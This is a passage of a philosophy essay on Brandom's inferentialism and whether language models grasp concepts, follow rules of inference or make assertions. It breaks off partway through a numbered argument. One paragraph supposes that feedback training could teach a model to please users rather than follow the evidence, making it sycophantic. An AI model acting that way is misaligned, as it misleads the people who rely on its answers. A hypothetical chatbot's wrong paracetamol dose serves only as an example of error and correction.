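In a paper in *Towards an Analytic Pragmatism* (Amoretti, Penco and Pitto, 2009), Brandom distinguishes two abilities that a person needs in order to report that something is green. The first is responding reliably to green things. The second is knowing something about what follows from a thing's being green and what counts for or against it. A pigeon can have only the first, and a colour-blind person only the second. Brandom argues that no language could consist entirely of observation reports, because a report that never served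 as a reason for anything else would not be a claim.

Language-exit moves go in the other direction, from a commitment to an action. Someone who reasons "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it" takes on a commitment to make something true, which a competent agent can reliably do. Brandom holds that this reasoning doesn't need the further premise that the speaker wants to stay dry, because to have that preference *is* to be committed to reasoning in this way. He treats duties similarly. To accept that civil servants must treat the public with respect is to accept that a civil servant should reason from "This would be disrespectful" to "I shall not do it". Brandom claims that any community, even one of computers, would be giving and asking for reasons if its members observed, acted, relied on each other's word and treated claims as related in the ways described.

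It is less clear whether entry and exit moves belong to the *meaning* of words. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom (2007) separates three positions. Weak inferentialism holds only that a sentence would mean something else if all its inferential connections were different, which almost nobody denies. Hyper-inferentialism holds that inferences between sentences are enough to fix what every sentence means. Brandom accepts this for logical words such as "and" but finds it very implausible for "red". A person could know that scarlet things are red, that red things are coloured and that nothing red is green, and still not know that we apply the word to red things when we see them.

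Brandom defends strong inferentialism, the view that inferential connections are enough to determine a concept's content if we count them broadly. Using a concept commits the speaker to a connection between the circumstances in which it applies and the consequences of applying it, even when one or both lie outside language. Brandom imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people must shun whatever is associated with death. When its members see something white, they avoid it. Neither the seeing nor the avoiding is a sentence, but using their word for white commits them to the step from one to the other, so the word differs somewhat in meaning from ours.

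In *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, Simonelli (2023) objects that strong inferentialism is circular. Under its entry rule for "red", someone who sees a red thing is entitled to call it red. To understand this rule, we must already know what it is for a thing to be red, which the theory was supposed to explain. A rule that leads from one sentence to another avoids this problem because it only mentions the word "red" without using it. Simonelli proposes to bring perception in through sentences about perceivers. From "The ball is in front of Ruth", "The ball is red" and "The lighting is good", we may infer "Ruth sees that the ball is red".

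Simonelli also argues that Brandom's theory, properly understood, is hyper-inferentialist, despite what Brandom says about it. The charge of circularity is serious if a theory of meaning must explain "red" without relying on anyone's grasp of red. But if the theory need only describe what competent speakers do, it can use the word "red" in describing them.

These views differ on what a language model trained only on text would need to mean *red* by "red". Under hyper-inferentialism, mastering the connections between sentences would be enough. Under strong inferentialism, something must also connect the word to red things, but that connection need not depend on each speaker's own sight, since colour-blind people can understand colour words while relying on others to report the colours of things.

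### How reasoning produces recombination

Only whole sentences can be premises or conclusions, so Brandom begins with the roles of sentences in reasoning and then has to explain how names and predicates have content. Evans began with the parts of thoughts, and explained the thought that Mary is tall as a combination of the ability to think of Mary and a grasp of what it is to be tall.

Brandom's method, which comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, is to substitute one expression for another and see which inferences remain good. Two expressions have the same role if exchanging them never turns a good inference into a bad one. Suppose that a community already uses some sentences about two dogs, Rex and Fifi:

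1. Its members treat "Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal" as a good inference. They also accept it with "Fifi" in place of "Rex".
2. The inference remains good whichever name we put in. Its goodness must depend on "is a dog" and "is a mammal", so these predicates have a role that does not depend on any particular name.
3. The members also accept that Rex is the dog next door. This entitles them to replace "Rex" with "the dog next door" in ordinary sentences about him, and to change it back. The name therefore has a role that does not depend on any particular predicate.
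4. They have often said that Rex is lame, and they infer from this that he cannot run fast. Nobody has ever said that Fifi is lame. But they know which inferences involving "is lame" survive a change of name, and which substitutions they may make for "Fifi". They can therefore work out what would follow from the new sentence.

The use of some sentences thus determines the use of their words, which in turn determines the use of new sentences made from those words. This is very close to the generality constraint. Someone who can reason with "Rex is lame" and "Fifi is a dog" in this way can also reason with "Fifi is lame" and "Rex is a dog". They can do so *because* they have separate abilities with the names and the predicates, which is what Heck's strong form requires.

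In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom also uses substitution to explain the difference between names and predicates. Replacing one name with another for the same thing gives an inference that holds in both directions. If Rex is the dog next door, "Rex barked" implies "the dog next door barked", and vice versa. Replacing a predicate may give an inference that holds in only one direction. "Rex is a dog" implies "Rex is a mammal", but a mammal need not be a dog.

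If the derivation works, it connects the two tests for having concepts, because a speaker whose reasoning follows these patterns of substitution will recombine names and predicates as a result. But success at recombination is not evidence of an ability to reason, since the program that joins every name on a list to every predicate recombines without reasoning. The derivation also does not show that every reasoner must recombine, because it begins with people whose sentences already have repeatable parts. A creature might in principle have a few unstructured signals and treat some of them as reasons for others.

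### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore think that Brandom has the order of explanation wrong, and that a concept is first of all a means of thinking *about* something. In *Brandom's Burdens* (2001), they ask which inferences give a concept its content. Traditionally, the answer is inferences that are good because of meaning alone, such as the one from "cat" to "animal". Brandom can't give this answer because he explains meaning in terms of inference, so he can't use meaning to pick out the right inferences.

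Brandom counts material inferences in general as part of a concept's content, including the one from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon". But thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, and no rule of language could make it do so. There are countless such facts, and we don't know most of them. If grasping a concept meant mastering all the material inferences that involve it, *Brandom's Burdens* concludes, "only God has any concepts".

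If content is inferential role, it is also hard to see how two people could share a concept. Suppose one person thinks that being a dog implies being an animal and another does not. They would seem to mean different things by "dog", and so to be talking past each other when they appeared to disagree. Brandom answers that a concept's content depends on which inferences are correct, not on which ones each person makes. A metallurgist understands "tellurium" far better than most of us do, but when we use the word we become answerable for the consequences the metallurgist knows about. Fodor and Lepore reply that people who disagree about an inference also disagree about whether it is correct. Brandom's answer then only replaces the question of which inferences matter with the question of which norms matter.

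Brandom has another answer, which is to deny that communication requires identical contents. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, notes that both sides usually look for a division between the inferences that fix meaning and the rest, whereas Brandom tries to do without one. On Brandom's account, understanding others means tracking what follows from their words given their beliefs and given one's own. Before Ruth changed her mind, Tom could have said, "Ruth believes *of this blackberry* that it is a raspberry." The words "of this blackberry" express Tom's view of what she is talking about, and the rest expresses her claim. He can use what she says without agreeing with her about what it implies.

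This seems to be enough for conversation. Fodor and Lepore would say that it abandons the idea that people literally share concepts, and whether two people have the same concept does depend on who is keeping score. Anyone who wants to test for concepts must similarly accept that there is no fixed list of inferences a speaker must draw to have the concept *dog*. Missing one such inference is weak evidence that a speaker lacks the concept, but missing nearly all of them, as the parrot does with "red", is strong evidence.

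Fodor and Lepore's best-known objection is that inferential roles do not compose. We understand new phrases because their meanings depend on the meanings of their parts. Yet people infer "dangerous" from "rattling snake", and this inference doesn't seem to come from the roles of "rattling" and "snake", since many rattling things and many snakes are harmless. The inference comes from a fact about certain snakes. Fodor and Lepore conclude that if a phrase has an inferential role that its parts do not determine, then inferential role cannot be meaning.

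One reply draws on Brandom's use of substitution. In *Do inferential roles compose?*, McCullagh doubts that theories like Brandom's have to satisfy such a strict requirement, but argues that a theory based on substitution can satisfy it and still account for Fodor and Lepore's examples. Brandom gives a different reply in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). He argues that to understand new sentences, we only need to be able to work out their roles step by step, even if a sentence's role depends on more than its own parts. He defines "not" so that whatever entails "It is red" is incompatible with "It is not red", which means that "It is scarlet" is incompatible with "It is not red". To know this, we must know what "scarlet" excludes, although the word does not occur in "It is not red". But once we know what all the simple sentences exclude, we can work out what their negations exclude, then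 what the negations of those exclude, and so on.

This weakens the argument that only composition could explain how we understand new sentences, but it does not settle whether sentences or words come first. In a later rejoinder, Fodor and Lepore point out that the meaning of a sentence doesn't determine the meanings of its words. Suppose that "John" referred to Mary, "Mary" referred to John, and "loves" meant "is loved by". "John loves Mary" would still be true in exactly the same circumstances. Other sentences, such as "John is tall", might expose the switch, but one could reinterpret their predicates too. Brandom could reply that a switch that changes no inference doesn't change what anyone is saying. Fodor and Lepore believe that words refer to things before they play any part in reasoning, so they would still see a difference.

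Brandom also disagrees with McDowell about where the authority of reasons comes from. Brandom thinks people create norms by treating one another as committed and entitled, so there would be no concepts without a community of scorekeepers. McDowell thinks reasons have force whether or not anyone is keeping score, and that a child who learns a language comes to recognise them.

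## Can training teach a model rules, or only regularities?

Brandom allows that a community of computers could give and ask for reasons, but he is much less confident that anyone could program them to do it. He explains why in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (2007), a lecture that became a chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). No chatbot of the time could hold a real conversation, but part of the lecture concerns abilities that come from training, as the abilities of today's chatbots do.

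### Building speech out of simpler abilities

Brandom starts with the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who talk to it cannot tell it from a human speaker. He accepts this as a test of thinking. If nobody could tell a machine from other speakers, however long the conversation lasted and whatever it was about, he sees no point in denying that the machine was really talking. But he doubts that a program could enable a machine to pass such a test.

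The usual argument that a program could think was that thinking consists in manipulating symbols according to rules, which is what computers do. Brandom points out that this assumes thinking is the one thing a computer cannot simulate without actually doing it. Computers also manipulate symbols to model traffic, the weather and forest fires, but they don't produce any of these by modeling them. Brandom sets the claim about symbols aside and asks whether we can break an ability down into simpler ones, which we can ask about any ability, whether or not it involves symbols.

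We can do this with long division. Someone who can multiply and subtract can also divide, by following a procedure that says what to multiply, what to subtract and when to stop. People can learn to multiply and subtract before they can divide, so the procedure really does build a new ability out of others. Wiggling a finger is probably different, because we don't do it by doing something else. The thesis that Brandom attacks treats speech like long division:

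*There is a set of abilities that something unable to speak could have, and an algorithm that combines them into the ability to speak a language.*

Without the condition about things unable to speak, the thesis would be trivial, since the set could simply contain the ability to speak.

Brandom opposes the thesis by looking for an ability that every speaker needs and that no algorithm could build in this way. His best candidate is updating one's other beliefs when one belief changes. Every speaker needs it because, on his account, understanding a claim means knowing how it would change what one is committed and entitled to.

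Updating is difficult because the effect of a new belief depends on what else one believes, and any belief could turn out to matter to any inference. Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments*, gives the example of striking a dry, well-made match. We expect it to light, but not in a strong electromagnetic field, unless it is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks such fields. Even then, we would not expect it to light if there were no oxygen in the room.

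Language adds to the difficulty, because speakers can define new properties without limit. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge comes on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, including those in the kitchen floor. This gives nobody a reason to worry about whether the floor will hold. But we can't draw up a permanent list of properties to ignore, because for each of them we can invent a situation in which it matters. If the fridge were wired to a bomb under the floor, for example, it would matter that the floor was now made of fridgeons. A speaker therefore has to know what to ignore in each inference. AI researchers met a version of this difficulty when they tried to program machines to keep track of a changing world, and called it the frame problem.

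Brandom's argument then runs as follows:

1. Nobody can speak without being able to ignore most of the things they could consider when they update their beliefs.
2. Nobody can ignore something that they are unable to consider.
3. Only a speaker can consider properties like being a fridgeon, because it takes a language to define them.
4. Only speakers, therefore, have the ability to ignore what is irrelevant in this way.
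5. We have no reason to expect that an algorithm could build this ability out of the abilities of non-speakers.

Brandom says that he has no knock-down argument, and the last step is weak. An ability can have simpler parts even if only speakers have it. For example, only people who can do long division can tell when to stop dividing, but they do it by multiplying and subtracting. Schaefer likewise complains that Brandom never clearly explains why the ability to ignore things must be a building block rather than something built from simpler abilities. Brandom answers in a footnote that we have no idea how to build it. That may have been true in 2007, but not knowing how to build it doesn't show that it can't be built.

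### The lioness and the fridge

Schaefer's main reply is that animals face the same problem and manage without language. A lioness that sees a young animal nearby should usually pounce, but she should stay where she is if it is a young elephant and its parents are close. Almost anything she finds out by looking, listening or moving about might affect what she should do next, and she can combine these sources of information in a very large number of ways. A pet dog may learn that it is not allowed on the bed, that nobody will punish it while its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means the owner is back. It has to combine all three to know when to get down.

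Animals also ignore things they could attend to. A lioness stalking a zebra ignores whether the pebble by her left paw is smaller than the zebra, and whether she should spin round three times. She could learn to consider spinning, and would have to if a circus fed her only when she spun. Schaefer thinks people are in the same position with fridgeons, which most ignore until they have to pass a philosophy exam. Whatever lets the lioness ignore what is irrelevant could then be one of the building blocks of speech.

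The comparison requires only that the lioness face an open-ended range of considerations of her own. Brandom could answer that no circus could teach her about fridgeons, but the comparison doesn't require her to learn about them. One might also object that her range is very large but still limited. This seems to make little difference in practice, because a creature that has no time to check every possibility needs some way of leaving most of them out, whether there are a billion or infinitely many.

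Schaefer also suggests why the problem seems worse for people. Speakers expect one another to justify what they believe, so we assume that they must have a principled reason for everything they leave out. We don't assume this about lions. According to Schaefer, a person's surroundings, conditioning and biological interests largely determine what that person attends to, and reasons matter only when someone asks for them. This makes it less surprising that something without language, or a machine, might be able to pick out what is relevant, though Schaefer admits that it does not explain how anyone does so. The account also fits McDowell's requirement better than it might seem to, because a thinker can be able to question any belief when there is reason to without having already questioned them all.

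### Abilities that come from training

Brandom raises another objection to his own view. Infants start out unable to speak and then learn to, and our remote ancestors somehow did the same. If speech cannot be built out of simpler abilities, this seems inexplicable.

Brandom answers that an algorithm is not the only way to get from one ability to another. People who can draw realistic horses can perhaps learn to draw realistic human faces. There need not be a list of simpler abilities that together make up drawing a face, even if we might credit good hand-eye coordination. It may just be a fact about human beings that those who have the first ability can acquire the second with practice. He describes the basic unit of such training as a cycle in which the trainer presents something, the learner responds, the trainer reacts, and the reaction changes how the learner will respond in future.

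Brandom thinks the two routes, algorithms and training, call for different kinds of evidence. We can work out by reasoning alone whether an algorithm turns multiplication and subtraction into division, but we have to try a course of training to find out whether it will give a certain kind of creature a certain ability. Even schoolteachers often have to find out by trying. Brandom reports that they have a sequence of lessons and tests that teaches addition to any child who can count, but that much research has failed to produce one for subtraction.

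For each token, a transformer computes how much weight to give each earlier token. Training shapes how it does this, and developers do not write down what the language model should treat as relevant. Whether such training can produce a speaker is therefore an empirical question by Brandom's own standard. His argument about updating does not answer that question, just as it does not show that children cannot learn to talk.

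Language models also give us reason to doubt Brandom's pessimism about algorithms. A computer runs a trained model by multiplying and adding numbers in an order that a program fixes completely. A pocket calculator can multiply and add, but it cannot speak. If a language model can speak, then there is an algorithm that combines the abilities of non-speakers into speech, although training found it and no programmer could have written it out. Brandom might say that the trained weights already contain the ability that the algorithm was supposed to build. But the weights are numbers, and a computer can multiply by them without understanding what they are for.

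Someone who accepts Brandom's argument could instead conclude that language models do not really speak. That conclusion would need other support, because the argument gives only a reason to doubt that such an algorithm would ever be found. Critics of language models have found that support in Brandom's account of rules.

### Why a rule is neither a formula nor a habit

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines teaching a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil is puzzled and thinks he was continuing in the same way.

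The teacher could state the rule more fully, for example by telling the pupil to add the same amount after 1000 as before it. The pupil might misunderstand this too, and take "the same amount" to mean 2 below 1000 and 4 above it. Every formula leaves open how to apply it. If applying a rule correctly always required another rule that told us how, we would need a third rule for applying the second, and could never begin. This regress follows from the view that every norm is an explicit rule, which Brandom calls *regulism*. We must therefore do at least some things correctly without consulting a rule.

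Brandom also rejects *regularism*, the view that following a rule is simply behaving in a regular way. A rule settles what the pupil *ought* to write, even when the pupil writes something else. The numbers the pupil actually writes are regular, since they fit the formula "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many formulas, which would continue it in different ways. If a rule were only a regularity in what someone does, we could always find one that the person had followed, and nobody would ever make a mistake.

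Brandom himself thinks norms exist first in how people respond to one another. The teacher treats 1004 as wrong without having to cite a formula, and in time the pupil starts to treat some continuations as wrong too. Brandom holds that the teacher's corrections can themselves be right or wrong, which is his reply to the objection that he has only replaced the pupil's habits with the teacher's habit of correcting. He does not try to explain norms entirely in terms of something else, so on his account a description of a person or a machine that leaves out right and wrong, however detailed, cannot be a description of rule-following.

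### The argument against language models

*If God Looked Into AIs* by Sambrotta (2023) applies these ideas to ChatGPT. It begins with a call by the journal *Nature* and two associations concerned with scientific publishing to ban crediting ChatGPT as an author of papers, on the grounds that it cannot take responsibility for them. *Nature* and the associations still allowed that AI might make real contributions to science. Sambrotta thinks these positions are inconsistent, because anything that cannot take responsibility for its words does not understand them either.

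Sambrotta grants that computers can draw conclusions from premises and detect contradictions. But these abilities are dispositions, and a word's inferential role depends on norms that speakers bind themselves to follow. A program's internal states cannot provide those norms, for much the same reason that formulas could not help the pupil. Something would have to interpret the internal state, and that interpretation would also need interpreting. The paper's title adapts Wittgenstein's remark that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of.

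On this view, a learner can gain the ability to follow rules only through training in which others treat its moves as right or wrong and reward or punish it accordingly. Sambrotta thinks we cannot yet train machines this way, because they cannot suffer or enjoy anything and so cannot appreciate punishment or reward. Later systems might be different.

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026) relies more on how developers train the models. Sambrotta's *Commentary* (2026) reports and endorses its argument. The article holds that human learners become speakers because other people correct them, which means holding them to commitments they are then expected to defend or give up. It argues that the norms guiding a model's training remain statistical, even when human ratings add some correction. The model learns which words tend to go together, not which claims support or exclude one another.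 Sambrotta concludes that the model responds to norms of a different kind, without even the partial grasp of the norms of inference that a small child might have, and that greater fluency would only make it a better simulation. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws a similar contrast in terms of scorekeeping, arguing that an algorithm's output can prompt people to keep score without the algorithm keeping any.

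Sambrotta's two papers are hard to reconcile. According to the first, following a rule does not depend on what goes on inside the rule-follower. If so, finding only statistics inside a model should not count against the claim that it follows rules, just as finding only neurons inside a person does not. But the second paper treats the statistical origin of the model's behaviour as decisive.

Sambrotta also maintains that behaviour alone can never establish that something understands. Brandom is less strict in his lecture, where he counts a machine as talking if no conversation could ever tell it apart from other speakers. The objection to regularism does not require Sambrotta's stricter view. It shows that following a rule does not *consist in* regular behaviour, but behaviour may still be good evidence of it, and is the only evidence a teacher has that a pupil has learned to add.

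### Whether inferential roles are enough

Other philosophers think that Brandom's account favours language models, or at least suits them. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose it as an alternative to distributional semantics, the theory most often used to explain these models. Distributional semantics holds that a word's meaning depends on the words it tends to occur with. They see a match between several features of Brandom's theory and the design of transformers. For instance, the theory does not start from a relation between words and things, and a transformer receives only text. The theory also lets a sentence's role depend on more than the sentence's own parts, and what a transformer computes for a word depends on all the text before it.

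The match makes Brandom's theory a natural way to describe what a model does. It does not answer the objection from rule-following, because a system could be sensitive to context in this way and still only have habits. The match is also imperfect, since Brandom begins with whole sentences, whereas a model predicts one token at a time. This may not matter much, because people also produce sentences a word at a time.

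Whether a language model's words have meanings depends heavily on how strictly we define a role. The Czech philosopher Jaroslav Peregrin, whom Sambrotta quotes, writes that any web of relations among expressions gives them roles, and that we may regard these roles as their "meanings". By that standard a language model's words have meanings, but so do the entries in a computerised thesaurus. Sambrotta adds the requirement that rules confer the roles. *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) takes a middle position, explaining meaning by the relations among a system's internal states and arguing that language models probably capture important aspects of it. These relations are facts about how the system works, so they are closer to Sambrotta's dispositions than to Brandom's norms.

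Ryan Simonelli, who defends hyper-inferentialism, the view that inferences between sentences are enough to fix meaning, has also written about language models. Sambrotta cites his *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) as proposing that something could understand concepts without being conscious. This fits hyper-inferentialism, because if no rule of meaning has to mention what a speaker sees or feels, a system that sees and feels nothing could in principle master all the rules, including those for "red" and "pain". Sambrotta's earlier paper rules this out by making suffering a condition of being trained in a norm.

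That condition seems too strong. On Brandom's account, Ruth would have lost authority if she had ignored Tom's evidence about the berry, and that loss would have been a sanction whether or not she minded. In the later paper, Sambrotta no longer rests the case on feeling, and says that models lack not only sentience but also normative status, the standing of a speaker whom others can hold to a claim.

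*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, rejects the whole approach. They argue that words have meaning only when the right intentions lie behind them, and that language models have no such intentions. They accept neither the reply that a model could borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers nor the reply that conceptual roles are enough for meaning. They do accept that the outputs *seem* meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. People also gain knowledge from a barometer, though it doesn't mean anything by its readings.

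Brandom would say that Hattiangadi and Schoubye have the explanation backwards. An intention to tell someone that a berry is ripe already has content, which on his view comes from its place in reasoning. If he is right, we cannot first check whether a model has intentions and then decide whether its words have meaning, since both depend on whether its states play the right part in giving and answering reasons. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, passing the test of answerability to reasons would not be enough for meaning. Their objection applies equally to every account that starts from inference, so it gives no special reason to think that statistical training is the problem.

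### Does the argument rule out people too?

The rule-following argument can be set out like this:

1. Developers train a language model to reproduce statistical regularities in text.
2. What the model has learned is therefore a set of statistical regularities.
3. Conforming to a regularity is not the same as following a rule.
4. The model therefore follows no rules of inference, however well it seems to reason.

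The second step commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Suppose a network is trained on a billion correct sums to predict the digits after each equals sign. It might memorise the sums, or it might learn to add and carry digits much as a schoolchild does. The training objective is the same in both cases, so to find out what the network learned, we would have to give it new sums or examine how it works. *Meaning Without Reference* makes the general point that we can't determine what a model's states mean from its training data or its objective.

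The fourth step does not follow from the third. Following a rule is more than conforming to a regularity, but everyone who follows a rule does conform to one. We can describe a child's learning without mentioning right or wrong, and nobody thinks that this shows the child has learned no rules:

| Learner | A description without norms | A description with norms |
|---|---|---|
| A child learning "red" | Some connections between neurons become stronger and others weaker | The child learns that it is wrong to call a lemon red |
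| A chatbot in training | Some weights increase and others decrease | The chatbot learns that it is wrong to contradict its own evidence |

Critics may well reject the description in the bottom right-hand corner, but the description to its left gives them no reason to. Sellars said that placing a state in the space of reasons is not describing it empirically. If he was right, an empirical description can't show by itself that a state has no place there. In *Going Whole Hog*, a defence of the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call a person who dismisses a model as "just" some mechanism the "Just an X" sceptic. To be consistent, such a sceptic would also have to say that people are just cells.

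None of this shows that a model *has* learned rules. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) rejects an argument that language models do not think because they are not rational, but suggests that if they do think, they probably think only by association. Association could explain why someone says "ripe" on hearing "red", but it less naturally explains why Ruth stops saying "ripe" when she learns that the berry is a blackberry. However, a language model takes in the whole conversation, so it might associate one answer with conversations about raspberries and another with conversations about blackberries. To tell this apart from reasoning, we would need to test the model on combinations of claims that are unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

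A better version of the argument compares what counts as a mistake in the two kinds of training. A parent corrects a child's reasoning when the conclusion doesn't follow, whereas pretraining penalizes a network for giving a low probability to the word an author actually wrote. If the author argued badly, the network does best by predicting the bad argument, so the standard that shapes it really does differ from the norms of inference.

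The difference is smaller than it looks, because the training texts are full of people correcting each other. Recognising a refutation helps to predict what someone will write after it, so a network might learn to distinguish good reasons from bad ones in order to predict both. It would then be able to recognise good reasons, but would not yet have any tendency to prefer them.

Later training changes the standard. Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that one can attribute understanding to chatbots trained on feedback, but not to language models as such. Posttraining follows Brandom's cycle quite closely, with a human rater in the trainer's place. A rater who marks down an answer for contradicting itself applies a norm of inference. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose results a program can check, so the standard is whether the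 answer is correct, and models now find proofs that no text contained.

Sambrotta replies that a rater only grades a response, whereas a parent holds the child to a commitment. But if the same responses received the same grades, the weights would not depend on whether the raters thought of the model as a responsible speaker. The raters' attitude therefore cannot explain why the model would fail to acquire an *ability*. It may still affect whether the model has the *status* of someone who is committed to what they say, because on Brandom's account people acquire that status partly through how others treat them.

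Ratings also raise Wittgenstein's problem in a practical form. People tend to give good marks both to answers that are well supported and to answers they like. Most of the time these are the same answers, so the ratings fit the rule "say what the evidence supports" and the rule "say what will please the person asking" about equally well, just as the pupil's numbers up to 1000 fitted two rules. The two rules require different answers when the person asking is mistaken and would dislike being corrected. A model that had learned the second rule would then be sycophantic and agree with the user against the evidence.

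## Who is committed when a model makes a claim?

A commitment always belongs to somebody. If Ruth calls a berry a raspberry and Tom calls it a blackberry, they disagree, but Ruth contradicts herself only if she makes both claims. So to test whether a speaker's commitments are consistent, we need to know which claims come from that speaker. This is rarely in doubt with people, because each person has one body and one memory. But a chatbot holds a huge number of conversations at once, and it may carry nothing over from one to the next.

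### A wrong dose

Suppose that on Monday Anna asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. It answers 6 grams and works out that this is twelve 500-milligram tablets. The usual maximum is 4 grams. Anna types in the line from the packet leaflet that gives this limit. The chatbot apologises and corrects the limit to 4 grams and the number of tablets to eight. On Tuesday she asks again in a new conversation, and the chatbot answers 6 grams.

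On Monday the chatbot did much of what the test of answerability to reasons requires. It drew a consequence from its claim, gave up the claim when it met a good reason, and corrected what depended on it. On Tuesday it looks as though it had given up nothing. There are five candidates for the speaker, and they give different accounts of what happened:

| Candidate | What it withdrew on Monday | What happened on Tuesday |
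|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, since the conversation did not change them | The same numbers produced the same error |
| The single conversation | "6 grams" and "twelve tablets" | A new speaker made the mistake for the first time |
| The persona | "6 grams" and "twelve tablets" | It repeated a claim that it had taken back |
| The company | Nothing, unless someone there learned of the error and acted | Its product was still faulty |
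| Nobody | Nothing, because nobody had made a claim | Anna read another false sentence |

The two conversations share the same weights, but the weights are a poor candidate for the speaker. While the answer in Anna's conversation is 4 grams, the same weights may be producing "6 grams" for another user, Ben. They can also generate the lines of both a careful pharmacist and a quack in one story, and we wouldn't say that the weights held both opinions. They are more like a brain, which makes a person's claims possible but doesn't make them itself.

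Treating each conversation as a separate speaker fits how the model works, because the text so far shapes everything it writes next. On this view, the withdrawal on Monday was complete. But the speaker also disappears when Anna closes the window, so if the chatbot had promised to remember the right dose, no speaker would have been left to keep the promise.

The persona is the character, with its own name and manner, that developers train a model to keep up in every conversation. Anna means the persona when she complains that the chatbot told her something else yesterday. But the persona can be committed to 4 grams with Anna and, at the same moment, to 6 grams with Ben. Brandom would allow this, since people can have incompatible commitments without noticing. However, a person who is shown the conflict can correct it in all their later dealings, whereas if Anna points it out to the chatbot,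 the correction applies only in her own conversation.

### Speaking for the company

Several philosophers hold that a chatbot speaks on behalf of people. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes Philip Nickel's view that it is absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, and Green and Michel's that such systems speak for the engineers who designed them. On this view, the company or its engineers told Anna that the limit was 6 grams.

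Löhr agrees that this works for purchases. If you order chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and socks arrive, Amazon owes you an apology. It works less well for the dose, because nobody at the company chose the figure or knew that Anna had asked. A lawyer can speak for a client because the client has given permission. Sambrotta objects that in ordinary use of a chatbot, we can't identify anyone who has authorized it to speak for them.

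This leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where we would normally hold someone responsible but nobody fits the role. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 with examples such as a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Löhr thinks that speech creates a special kind of gap, because a speaker owes the truth to the particular person they are addressing. A friend who wrongly tells you that the bank is open on Sunday owes you an apology. Amazon may have a duty to give its customers a product that works, but that is different from a speaker's duty to tell a listener the truth.

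Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or decide that chatbots do not really speak, which would leave us with no language for describing what they do. Löhr prefers to broaden the notion.

Answering *for* a claim is different from having *made* it. A publisher may have to answer for a misprint in a medical handbook that it never meant to assert. But Löhr's case against holding the company responsible relies on an imagined assistant that keeps learning after it is sold, so its maker no longer controls it. Anna's chatbot learned nothing lasting from her, and only the company can stop it from repeating the error to everyone else.

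The other side of the dilemma is also less alarming than Löhr suggests. We can call a handbook with a misprint wrong and misleading even though it asserts nothing. Those words leave out part of what happened on Monday, however, because the model changed the number of tablets when it was shown a leaflet, and a handbook can't do that.

### Partial, sanctioned and pretended assertions

Williams and Bayne, whose view Sambrotta discusses, put chatbots somewhere between speakers and things that do not speak, like small children learning to talk. On this view, the chatbot made a partial assertion on Monday and partially withdrew it. Even the repeated mistake seems to fit, since a toddler who has just learned that a cat isn't a dog may call the next cat a dog. But toddlers learn from repeated correction, while Anna could correct this chatbot every day for a year without any effect, unless the company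 used her conversations for training.

Sambrotta rejects the comparison with children because of how developers train models. A simpler objection is that a child is still learning and a finished chatbot may not be.

Butlin and Viebahn ask whether a chatbot is open to sanctions for what it asserts. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they consider three conditions: listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They argue that two early chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, fail the last condition because they have no interests. Anna's chatbot would presumably fail it too. She trusts it less after Tuesday, but that isn't bad for the chatbot. If she stops paying, the sanction falls on the company, which did not make the claim.

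Brandom's account does not need the last condition, so the sensitivity condition matters more here. The chatbot responded to Anna's objection on Monday, but on Tuesday it had kept no record of losing her trust, so the loss could not make it more careful.

Mallory explains talk with chatbots as make-believe. As Sambrotta describes the view, people treat the outputs *as if* an agent had asserted them. Such pretence can be useful. When we say that a town is on the heel of Italy, we pretend that Italy is a boot in order to say where the town really is. On this view, Anna wants information about paracetamol and pretends that a pharmacist is giving it to her. In Monday's story, the pharmacist made a mistake and took it back. Tuesday's conversation was a new story, so nobody contradicted themselves.

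This accounts for the repetition, but Anna wasn't pretending when she asked for a safe dose. Cappelen and Dever also reject the idea that our descriptions of ChatGPT are pretence. Mallory could reply that people can take part in make-believe without realising it. Even then, the pretence would not explain why the chatbot changed twelve tablets to eight, since a story could have continued in many ways and only eight followed from the leaflet.

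Sambrotta combines make-believe with "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but fail as assertions because no agent can take responsibility for them. A wedding fails in a similar way if the person conducting it has no authority to marry anyone. On this account, "6 grams" and the apology were both void, and nothing was withdrawn because nothing had been asserted. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends a stronger view, on which the words "6 grams" did not even have a literal meaning.

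The comparison with a void wedding fits the apology quite well, because nobody took on a duty to avoid the mistake in future. It fits the correction less well, because a void wedding leaves the couple still unmarried, whereas the chatbot reasoned from 4 grams after the correction. The category also assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether there is an agent who can be committed.

### Respect and keeping score

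Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the answer "nobody" from a claim about morality. The argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have a certain kind of respect for the listener.
2. Present-day language models cannot have this respect.
3. They therefore cannot be cooperative speakers.
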